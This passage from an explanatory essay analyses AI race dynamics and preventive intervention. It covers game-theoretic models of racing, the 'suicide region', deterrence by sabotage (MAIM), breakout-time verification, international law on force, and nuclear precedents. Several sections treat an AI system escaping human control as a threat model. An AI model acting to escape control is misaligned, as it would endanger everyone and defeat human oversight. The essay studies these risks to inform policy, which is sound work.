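In one of the paper's illustrations, *δ* is 1%. If *a* is 12%, both states wait when enmity is about 0.17 or lower. Above that, they start to take risks, even though both could get a safe technology by waiting.

A leader can wait most safely when enmity is low, or when the laggard is so far behind that it would have little chance of winning even by cutting corners. A laggard that could still win is more dangerous. It expects to lose if it waits, but it understands even its best technology poorly, so deploying it is risky. When enmity and the chance of success are both high enough, the laggard deploys anyway. The leader may then take more risks to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Under these conditions, the total risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete with a safer version. When enmity is only moderate, the laggard holds back,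 and a close race is riskier than an uneven one.

Making a technology safer can also increase the total risk, because states that would have waited may decide that it is now safe enough to use. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states can settle on never using the technology before it is fully safe if its most powerful version has a chance of disaster above about 20% per attempt. Once safety research lowers that chance below about 17%, they use it at every stage of the race. Further improvements reduce the total risk, but a small improvement can leave both states worse off than none. Lower enmity never raises the risk in this model.

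These results complicate the case for mild measures as well as drastic ones. Export controls or sabotage that put a hostile rival slightly behind could make it gamble, while a much larger setback might lead it to give up. Stafford and colleagues suggest that outside powers might reduce the danger by helping either the leader or the laggard, but warn against applying this too generally. They think it may work better to lower enmity or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides. Their main results hold in versions of the model with more than two states and without a perfectly safe final level. But the model assumes that a state's chance of finishing does not depend on the gap between it and its rival. If a large lead made a laggard's success impossible, the laggard would have less reason to gamble.

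In both of these models, competition makes developers reckless. A developer that pulls far ahead can become safer, because it no longer has to fear being overtaken. But Karnofsky worries about developers that don't believe in the danger, and they would have little reason to slow down however large their lead. The models therefore support intervention against a reckless leader only if its recklessness comes from its beliefs or aims rather than from the race. If it comes from the race, reassuring the leader could do more good than threatening it.

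### The suicide region

David Tan has a more pessimistic model, first circulated in December 2025. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who are both nearly able to deploy AGI. Five quantities determine what they do:

- *V* is the value of a safe AGI.
- *π* is the chance that the AGI is safe. It rises with the time spent on safety research, but by less and less.
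- *D* is the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe, whoever causes it.
- *I* is the cost of deploying.
- *S* is the share of the value that goes to the player who did not deploy. Tan expects it to be close to zero.

The player who deploys, the leader, can expect

(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the follower can expect

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels out. Leading is better whenever

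*V* > *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*],

which does not contain *D* at all. For deployment to be worthwhile in itself, however, the leader's payoff must be above zero, which requires

*V* > [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*].

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region. A player in this range deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss if its rival deploys. If the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), the region exists whenever a catastrophe is possible and would cause any loss. Tan's proof states a more complicated condition, but that condition does not follow from the two thresholds.

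For example, suppose *V* is 100, *π* is 80%, *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, and the follower gets none of *V*. The leader expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower expects −200. Each player would therefore rather deploy than let the other do so, although both would get zero if neither deployed. Leading is better than following when *V* exceeds 12.5, but it has a positive expected payoff only when *V* exceeds 262.5. If *D* rises tenfold, the first threshold stays at 12.5 and the second rises to about 2,513, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region between them.

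Tan compares this with the choice of a social planner who cares about both players. The planner counts the catastrophe twice and would deploy only if

*V* > [*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*.

In the example, that threshold is 512.5. Even a player that deployed only when it expected a profit would deploy too early, because it ignores its rival's loss.

The pressure grows if a player believes its system is safer than its rival's. The player gains an extra *D* × (*π*<sub>self</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>) by going first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If it thinks its AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, the premium in the example is 100. It would then deploy even a worthless AGI, at an expected loss of 210, because the expected loss from letting the rival deploy is 300. Both rivals can believe they are the safer one, although at most one can be right. The premium is an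 algebraic version of Karnofsky's inaction risk, and Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

The result depends on an assumption about what happens if a player waits. Tan takes it for granted that the rival will then deploy. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *r*, and that otherwise nobody does. With nothing for the follower, deploying is now better only if

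*πV* − *I* > (1 − *r*)(1 − *π*)*D*,

and the size of the catastrophe matters again. In the example, a player deploys only if it thinks the rival is more than 65% likely to do so. If *D* is ten times larger, it needs to be more than 96.5% sure. A greater shared danger therefore does deter players, unless they are almost certain that their rival will not be deterred.

This also explains why an earlier model from the research organisation RAND has the opposite result. Tan reports that in 2025 Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they model the choice before a race begins, while he models a race in which the opponent already accelerates by default. The disagreement is about whether a state in the middle of a race can still believe that its rival will stop.

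Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to make developers post collateral before deploying, which they lose if they deploy without independent safety certification. To close the suicide region completely, the collateral would have to be 2*D*, twice what each player would lose in a global catastrophe, and he concedes that nobody could pay this. Smaller sums would still discourage unsafe deployment somewhat. The second is to have the winner share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 49% of the value, and the share approaches half as *D* grows. But a winner whose AGI gives it complete dominance could refuse to pay, so this remedy needs an authority that can still enforce the promise after the race.

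Verification helps early on, because a developer that can see its rival is years away has time for safety work. Tan warns that verification could cause a sprint near the end if a laggard sees that the leader is about to finish. He also expects little from a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals the danger, because *D* cancels out. But if such a disaster made each side expect the other to hold back, it would lower *r*, which could stop the race.

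Tan's players cannot attack each other, so he concludes that they are forced to race. But his numbers also support an argument for force. A player who is sure that its rival will deploy expects to lose 130 even if it goes first. It would therefore accept a loss of up to 130 to stop the rival's project for certain, provided that it then held back its own. An agreement that both sides kept would bring the same benefit with a much smaller loss. The case for intervention is strongest when a rival is certain to deploy and no agreement can stop it.

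### Why a race may be self-defeating

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument assumes that the first state to build ASI gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions and argue that they count against racing.

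If ASI can overcome even a nuclear-armed state's defences, rivals have good reason to attack an ASI project before it is finished. A state could avoid this danger in only three cases. Its rivals might not understand what ASI could do, but then there would be no reason to race. The state might be able to hide the project, but this is unlikely because the project would need huge data centres. Or its rivals might think they were likely enough to win the race themselves, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety. Security also poses a dilemma, because rivals can keep up by stealing from a poorly protected project but may have to attack a well-protected one.

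The state also has to control what it builds, because a system able to defeat the world's armies would be just as dangerous to its own developer if it escaped control. The system's abilities would probably have to grow very fast for the state to gain such an advantage before others could catch up, which would leave less time to make it safe. Even an obedient ASI could destroy democracy at home by giving the few people in charge of it overwhelming power.

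Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Their example fits this description only if it is read as giving both states 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *h* expects 10*h* from restraint and 2*h* + (1 − *h*) from racing, so restraint is better whenever *h* is above 1/9. Verification would therefore not have to be perfect, and Katzke and Futerman think that satellites, auditors and whistleblowers could provide enough verification while ASI still requires the largest data centres.

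The paper does not derive these payoffs from data, and the conclusion changes with them. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would show restraint. If winning alone were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Winning alone means avoiding war, keeping control of the ASI and preserving the state's political system. A government that gives itself an 80% chance at each of these has only about a 51% chance of achieving all three. If failure is worth nothing, it should prefer mutual restraint unless winning alone is worth almost twice as much to it. A government that gives itself a 95% chance at each has about an 86% chance of achieving all three, so winning alone would need to be worth only about 17% more than mutual restraint.

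So the same situation can be a trust dilemma for a careful state and a prisoner's dilemma for an overconfident one. The careful state cannot rely on an agreement with a rival that would rather win alone. If it is sure the rival will race, then under these payoffs it should race too. The rival would hold back only if it learned how dangerous ASI is or faced a penalty large enough to make racing unattractive.

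Katzke and Futerman also show how a rational government might risk everyone's survival. Suppose the United States thinks its own ASI has a 10% chance of escaping human control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which it considers as bad as losing control, however it turns out. The United States will then build ASI. If an agreement with reliable verification lowered the chance of China building ASI to 5%, the United States would hold back. For states that share this view of the danger, the model supports an agreement over both racing and intervention. It also implies that a careful state that races may itself be attacked.

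### Preventive war as a commitment problem

War destroys lives and resources, so two states can usually divide what they are disputing in a way that both prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes fail to agree on a division is that a state cannot trust its rival to keep the agreement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) showed that war can break out for this reason even if both states understand each other's strength and intentions perfectly, because no higher authority can enforce their promises.

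He compares two states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. States face the same problem if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the disputed value. No peaceful settlement is then stable. If war costs each side 10% of the disputed value, a first-strike advantage of 15 percentage points still leaves room for a deal, but an advantage of 30 points does not.

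A state makes a pre-emptive attack because the other side may be about to strike, and a preventive attack to avoid being weaker later. A declining state might accept peace if the rising state promised it a large enough share in the future, but the rising state will be able to break that promise once it is strong. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the same inability to commit lies behind both kinds of attack, and behind fights over things that affect future bargaining power. For peace to hold, the temporarily stronger state must receive at least as much as it could secure by fighting now. If power is going to shift far and fast enough, the rising state is certain to want to go back on such a deal, so the stronger state fights while it still can.

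A formula makes this more precise. As in Powell's basic model, let the winner take everything that war does not destroy. Count the total value of what the states are dividing, now and in the future, as 1. Then:

- *w* is the declining state's chance of winning a war now, and *w′* is its chance after the shift.
- *d* is the share of the value that a war would destroy now, and *d′* is the share it would destroy after the shift.
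- *t* is the share of the total value that the states will enjoy before the shift happens.

By fighting now, the declining state expects *w*(1 − *d*). If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most everything until the shift, which is worth *t*. After that, the rising state will not accept less than it could win by fighting, (1 − *w′*)(1 − *d′*), and the declining state can hope for no more than the rest. It should therefore attack if

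*w*(1 − *d*) > *t* + (1 − *t*)[1 − (1 − *w′*)(1 − *d′*)].

Suppose that the declining state values each year 4% less than the one before, has a 60% chance of winning today, and would have only a 20% chance in 15 months. War destroys a tenth of the value. Fighting now is worth 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. About 5% of the total value falls before the shift, so waiting is worth at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.28, or about 0.32. The state should attack even if its rival offers to give up everything until then. Changing the numbers can reverse this:

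| Shift in the declining state's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Value of attacking | Most it can get by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 20% in 15 months | 10% | 0.54 | 0.32 | Attack |
| 60% to 55% in 15 months | 10% | 0.54 | 0.62 | Wait |
| 60% to 20% in 17 years | 10% | 0.54 | 0.64 | Wait |
| 60% to 20% in 15 months | 50% | 0.30 | 0.62 | Wait |
| 60% to 0% in 15 months | 50% now, nothing after the shift | 0.30 | 0.05 | Attack |

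Attacking is better than waiting only if the shift in power is both large and fast. A drop of a few percentage points is not enough, nor is a large one that takes decades, because the rising state then has time to compensate its rival. Waiting is also better when war would be very destructive, which is roughly how nuclear weapons keep the peace. People who expect a decisive advantage from AI have in mind a case where the rising state will soon be able to defeat its rival without suffering any damage. It would then no longer need to offer the rival anything, so even a war that destroys half of everything may look better to the rival than waiting.

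Economic growth very rarely shifts power this much and this quickly, according to *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018). The argument for preventive war over AI therefore holds only if AI is an exception, perhaps because of recursive self-improvement. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to ASI in this way and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops it. If AI instead spreads gradually and rivals can copy it, a deal is more likely under the same formula.

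Better information does not necessarily prevent war. Powell points out that Britain became more certain it would have to fight Germany as it learned more about Hitler's aims in the 1930s. In the same way, intelligence confirming that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could make an attack on that rival more likely. Powell also notes that a state may fight because defending against a threat forever may cost more than trying to eliminate it. Governments could face this choice if containing a dangerous AI project required heavy defence spending every year.

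Of these theories, the commitment problem comes closest to showing that a state could be forced to intervene. But it explains fights over power, and it gives careful and malicious states equal reason to attack each other. Careful developers that had already fallen behind militarily would also have little to gain from attacking, because they would no longer be strong enough to win. And if the danger is that a reckless rival will lose control of its AI, the rival would suffer too, so both states have an interest in stopping. The difficulty is verifying that both have stopped.

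If a rising state could bind itself, others would lose their reason to attack it. It might admit permanent inspectors or give up chips that would take years to replace. But Barnett warns that it may be unable to prove it has deleted a finished model. An agreement that only slowed AI down could also help. In the first case in the table, waiting becomes better than attacking if the shift in power takes more than about 11 years instead of 15 months, even though the rising state ends up just as strong.

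The formula also assumes that victory permanently settles the dispute. An attack that only delays the rival's project by a year or two gains much less, because the attacker soon faces the same shift in power again, now against a rival that expects an attack.

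## Whether states could stop a rival's AI project

Attacking a rising rival makes sense only if the attack works, which depends partly on whether spies can find the rival's AI project and whether damage to it would last. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) were optimistic about both in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

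### Deterrence by sabotage

The argument for MAIM starts with the threat to other states if one state raced for sole control of superintelligence. That state could lose control of its system, which would put everyone's survival at risk, or keep control and be able to dominate all the others. Its rivals have reason to stop the project in both cases, so it hardly matters to them whether the developer is reckless, malicious or careful.

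Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They also argue that the superpowers already live under this regime, because a large AI project is relatively easy to sabotage. Ideally, the threat alone would deter every state from making such a bid, and none would have to escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to physical attacks.

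They expect a moratorium to fail because armed forces would still want the dangerous capabilities it banned and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also expect an American crash programme to build superintelligence first to fail, because China would act before the United States finished it.

MAIM works only if states can detect a dangerous project in time and know which projects would provoke an attack. Data centres must also stay vulnerable, and the threat to attack them must be credible. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and make their projects more transparent to one another.

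### Detecting the project in time

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a similar regime, which they call Threat of Sabotage. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They focus on breakout time, which is how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Deterrence is stable only if rivals can detect a breakout and respond before it is complete. If *B* is the breakout time, *d* the time to detect it and *r* the time to respond, the condition is

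*d* + *r* < *B*.

Suppose a breakout takes 24 months with the chips a state has, while detection and response take three months each. The regime is then stable, with 18 months to spare. But training methods keep improving, which reduces the computing power needed. If breakout time shrinks in proportion, the slowest rate of improvement Barnett cites (threefold a year) would cut it to eight months after one year and to less than three after two, so the regime would fail during the second year. The fastest rate (sixtyfold a year) would cut it to 12 days after one year.

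States can lengthen *B* by dismantling data centres and chip factories. Barnett and Scher compare this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped existing warships. States can shorten *d* by letting rivals monitor them, as members of the Treaty on Open Skies did by allowing reconnaissance flights over their territory. But if AI systems can already automate AI research, even a small stock of chips may allow a quick breakout. States would then have to return to weaker systems and somehow prove that they had deleted the stronger ones.

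Detection also depends on how well developers protect their projects. Security has to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for foreign governments to follow the project's progress and sabotage it. A company would probably struggle to aim for that level, since a thief may be able to exploit the same weaknesses as an intelligence service.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Satellites can detect buildings and power lines but not a better training method. Barnett and Scher similarly write that rivals could probably notice and disrupt a very large training run, but might get no warning if a little further training on an existing model were enough.

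### Knowing where the line is

A state that makes a deterrent threat has to specify what will lead it to act. According to Barnett and Scher, rivals must be able to monitor this red line, it must correspond to the activity they want to prevent, and both sides must know about it. Their example is training a model that reaches a certain level of skill at cyberattacks.

A developer usually learns what its model can do by testing it after training, and a foreign government will learn this later, if at all. Rivals can observe the size of a data centre much earlier, but size is a poor guide to danger when training methods are improving quickly. A red line based on data centre size would therefore prohibit some harmless projects and allow some dangerous ones.

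Uncertain intelligence also makes false alarms likely. Suppose one large training run in 50 is dangerous, and an intelligence agency recognises 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, the agency would flag 18 dangerous ones and 49 harmless ones, so almost three-quarters of its alarms would be false. A government might accept that error rate for closer surveillance, but would be unlikely to accept it for a missile strike.

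The political scientist Michael Mazarr and two other RAND researchers published an early critique of MAIM. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* renews the objection that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive at different times in different fields. If so, no single step would be worth a war, and a state could go a long way without provoking one. But each side would also watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and the RAND critique warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

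### Doing lasting damage

Mazarr also doubts that the superpowers could carry out the threat. He argues that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hitting a few might be enough if one project were far ahead of the rest, but its owner could move the work to other sites. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says it is unclear whether cyberattacks would succeed.

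Sabotage that succeeds once may not keep working. Barnett and Scher note that each side will strengthen its defences while its enemies use up their methods, so eventually no working methods could be left. If, for example, a first operation delays a project by 12 months and each later one achieves half as much as the one before, the total delay will never exceed 24 months, however many operations follow. That might be enough time to negotiate an agreement, but it would not permanently stop a determined state from developing superintelligence.

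Projects can also become harder to attack before anyone tries. *Against racing to AGI* warns that the threat of a missile strike could be the only one left. Rivals would then have no intermediate steps for escalation, and Barnett and Scher think stability requires steps without large jumps in severity. They suggest that states agree early not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

The leading state might also reach superintelligence before anyone attacks, and Mazarr points out that it could then use the superintelligence to prevent an attack. A threat that works only until that point encourages states that are behind to attack early and the leader to move faster.

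Sabotage is also a weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation because it mostly stops the rival from succeeding, without punishing it for trying. Suppose a government values sole control of superintelligence at 100 and would lose an investment worth 5 if sabotage ruined its project. It would still try unless it thought sabotage was more than about 95% likely to succeed. If it instead risked a nuclear war that it valued at a loss of 10,000, a 1% chance of war would deter it. States could add other penalties to sabotage, but threats of heavier penalties are less credible.

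### Whether leaders would carry out the threat

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why governments might not attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. The United States and China, which lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop an activity that looks harmless. On this point they cite a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025).

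Rendall and colleagues also argue that leaders might attack anyway. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if the alternative were to let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They think an attack is most likely if the rival's AI is clearly undergoing rapid recursive self-improvement. But that is also when leaders would have the least time to act before the rival could defend itself. They may not believe in the danger until it is too late to stop the project easily, or at all.

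The decision rule for intervention gives a rough idea of how convinced they would have to be. Count domination by a rival, or loss of control over its AI, as equal to a nuclear war. An attack is then worthwhile only if its target would otherwise bring about one of these outcomes with at least the following probability:

| Illustrative action | Chance of stopping the project | Chance of nuclear war | Other costs | Probability needed |
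|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 30% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Physical attack on a state without nuclear weapons | 60% | 2% | 3% | 8% |
| Physical attack on a nuclear power | 60% | 15% | 5% | 30% |

With these numbers, a leader who puts the probability at 10% would secretly sabotage a nuclear-armed rival's project but would not bomb it. The last threshold would rise to about 61% if the leader considered domination half as bad as nuclear war, and fall to about 15% if the leader considered it twice as bad. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" as evidence that some officials consider defeat worse than the risk of annihilation.

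Much therefore depends on whether AI could make a state dominant. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI will find submarines and mobile missiles, or make missile defences able to stop every missile, so that nuclear weapons no longer deter attacks. Fearon disagrees and expects cheap countermeasures to work even against a superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* notes that losing the race would be much less frightening if it did not mean domination, because the losers could probably catch up. A state would then also have much less reason to launch a preventive attack, unless it feared that its rival would lose control of its AI.

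Both superpowers currently seem far from attacking. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead, while most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as building the best model. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They warn that American talk of a race could provoke one, and that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, more likely to end in war. *Against racing to AGI* shares two authors with their work, so the two are not independent.

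Defenders of MAIM reply that governments need less persuading than the critics think. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a cyber command needs little excuse to develop attacks on AI data centres, because spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology is part of its job even when the stakes are low. Many American security analysts already understand the strategic importance of AI, and Chinese analysts presumably do too. This is a good reason to expect covert sabotage, but a weaker one to expect open attacks, which a head of government would have to order knowing that the other side might retaliate.

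Covert sabotage can make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two rivals may each believe they would win. A state that does not know a rival has compromised its systems may enter a confrontation overconfident.

Experts disagree widely about how likely such a conflict is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. No state has openly attacked a nuclear power's AI project to prevent superintelligence, so neither view has a direct precedent.

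### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes what he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects and would watch each other's progress closely. The United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make its infrastructure and society harder to damage by dispersing and hardening data centres, greatly improving cybersecurity and preparing essential services to operate during a disruption.

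He argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, so each could always retaliate. MAIM would instead keep both sides permanently ready to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) also draws on the Cold War, and proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient.

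The proposal depends on AI advancing gradually. Mazarr thinks many gains will take years to produce a real advantage, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make new products. He concedes the situation could change if there were a single, profound threshold. If AI research became largely automated and one state's lead grew within months, its rivals might no longer trust their own resilience.

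If both superpowers make their AI projects resilient by hiding, hardening and dispersing them, neither will be able to stop its rival's project, even if that rival is about to lose control of its system. Such resilience would help with Mazarr's aim of preventing needless attacks but hinder Barnett and Scher's aim of keeping it possible to stop a catastrophic project. Resilience would still help against the smaller dangers that Mazarr considers more pressing, such as terrorists who design a pathogen with AI or a system that escapes and causes limited harm.

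### Promising not to dominate

A state that is ahead could also try to remove its rivals' reason to attack. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might convince other governments that it would never "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They say governments should weigh restraint against other strategies, but do not claim it is the best one.

The main difficulty is that a promise made today has to hold after the United States has become far more powerful. AI could make the country so rich that today's penalties would be trivial, and if it could dominate the world, it might no longer care about its reputation. Its intentions may also change as new people come to power or as overwhelming power changes the people already in charge.

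Spending money to show goodwill does not solve this. Suppose that avoiding a war is worth 50 to the United States whatever its intentions, and that an aggressive US government would gain a further 100 by dominating its rivals. If a gesture of goodwill costs 40, a restrained government gains 10 by making it and an aggressive one gains 110. Both will make the gesture, so rivals cannot use it to tell which kind of government they face. Patell and Guest point out that the aggressive government has more to gain than the restrained one from avoiding a war while it builds its AI.

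A penalty for breaking the promise works better in principle. If the United States placed assets worth 120 in escrow and forfeited them only if it trampled a rival, the aggressive government would lose a net 20 by doing so. As with the collateral in Tan's model, though, the gain from world domination might exceed any sum a state could deposit. The escrow would also have to stay out of reach of a state with overwhelming power.

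A stronger version would make trampling impossible. Developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI systems should behave, and train the systems to refuse requests that would violate it. But Patell and Guest acknowledge that nobody can yet make AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to verify that the United States had no secret systems, that nobody had retrained the ones they inspected, and that the AI would not help build a successor without the same limits. Even an AI that refused to attack might produce scientific advances that others could turn into weapons.

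Partial reassurance may be enough, though, because rivals are uncertain about much else. A rival might think there is an 80% chance that AI can give a state a decisive advantage, a 70% chance that the United States will get it first, and a 60% chance that the United States would then trample others. The product is about 34%, just above the earlier table's threshold for a physical attack on a nuclear power. If diplomacy and other measures halved the last figure, the product would fall to about 17%, which would still justify covert sabotage but not a physical attack.

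Restraint addresses only rivals' fear of being dominated. A government might convince everyone that it had no wish to conquer them and still lose control of its AI. Rivals of a reckless developer need evidence about the safety of its AI, which promises of peaceful intent do not provide.

### Halting development by agreement

Barnett and Scher prefer an agreement that addresses both dangers. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to monitor dangerous AI work and stop it on demand. Once they had the political will, they would use it to halt frontier development worldwide until researchers could show that it was safe to continue, which might take decades. A later MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a coalition led by the United States and China that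 would limit the computing power used in training and track AI chips to check compliance.

Barnett and Scher rate the level of each danger in four possible futures. In the first column, "loss of control" means AI escaping human control, and "lock-in" means a harmful political order becoming permanent.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
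| American national project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements, and MIRI has long argued that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Each rating is also conditional on the strategy working. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay the benefits of AI. They rank it above Threat of Sabotage because, they argue, deterrence addresses the struggle between states but may leave the technology unsafe. Even if the United States and China credibly promised not to dominate each other, both might rush to superintelligence for economic reasons.

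The two futures overlap. A sabotage regime with good monitoring and limits on data centres would resemble an Off Switch, because each side could see what the other was doing and stop it. States could therefore reach a halt in stages, starting with an agreement to avoid secret projects. A halt, in turn, would need some way to deal with states that refuse to join or cheat.

Yudkowsky gave the most extreme answer in a 2023 article for *Time*. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. On this view, a halt makes drastic intervention rarer and more predictable, since the rules are public and most of the world has accepted them, but it still relies on force against those who haven't.

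Milder penalties could do much to restrain a violator as long as it needs imported chips. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this dependence will last, because better algorithms will probably allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. They put more hope in sharing safety research. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so even enemies have reason to share solutions, just as the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

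### Who may lawfully use force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against one another. The International Court of Justice confirmed in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A state that publicly threatens to bomb a rival's data centres therefore needs a legal justification even if it never carries out the threat. Espionage and minor cyber operations generally do not count as force, although they may break other rules. Many governments and lawyers would treat a cyberattack as force if it caused damage comparable to that of a physical attack.

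The UN Charter's ban on force has two main exceptions. One is that the Security Council can authorise force if it finds a threat to international peace, which could in principle include an AI project. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a decision, so the Council will not authorise an attack on any of them. It could act only against a developer that none of the five wanted to protect.

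The second exception is self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack. The usual test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

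Training an AI system does not meet this test, even if its owner might use the system for an attack a year later. AI Frontiers argues that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. But many legal activities, including ordinary rearmament, can also lead to dominance. Some lawyers read imminence more broadly and would let a state use its last real opportunity to defend itself. Even they usually require the enemy to have clearly committed to an attack, and a state that is still building a general-purpose technology has not done that.

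Reckless developers fit the rules even less well. A state about to lose control of its AI by accident has not decided to attack anyone, so there is no attack to pre-empt. States facing a grave and imminent danger can plead necessity under international law, but this plea cannot excuse aggression. A treaty could fill part of the gap if its members consented in advance to inspections, penalties and forced shutdowns on their own territory, but it could not give them the right to bomb a state that had never joined.

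A government can rely on its police and courts at home, but a private company has no comparable power over its competitors. The right of self-defence in the UN Charter belongs to states, and a company that acts against a rival is subject to domestic criminal law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to damage someone else's computers without authorisation. The law exempts the authorised work of police and intelligence agencies, but not a company that believes its rival is about to cause a global catastrophe.

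If a government directed a company to attack a foreign project, the attack would generally count as the government's own under international law, and its limits on the use of force would apply. A careful company that fears a rival can lawfully protect its own systems, refuse to supply the rival, and take its evidence to the authorities.

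## What attempts to stop nuclear programmes show

Nuclear weapons provide the closest precedent for states using force to try to stop a technology they fear. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons, and describes many cases in which governments seriously considered an attack but held back. The survey predates the strikes on Iran that began in June 2025.

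### The fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project began as a response to what Karnofsky calls inaction risk. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt of this possibility. Many scientists who later joined the project thought an Allied bomb was the only protection against a German one.

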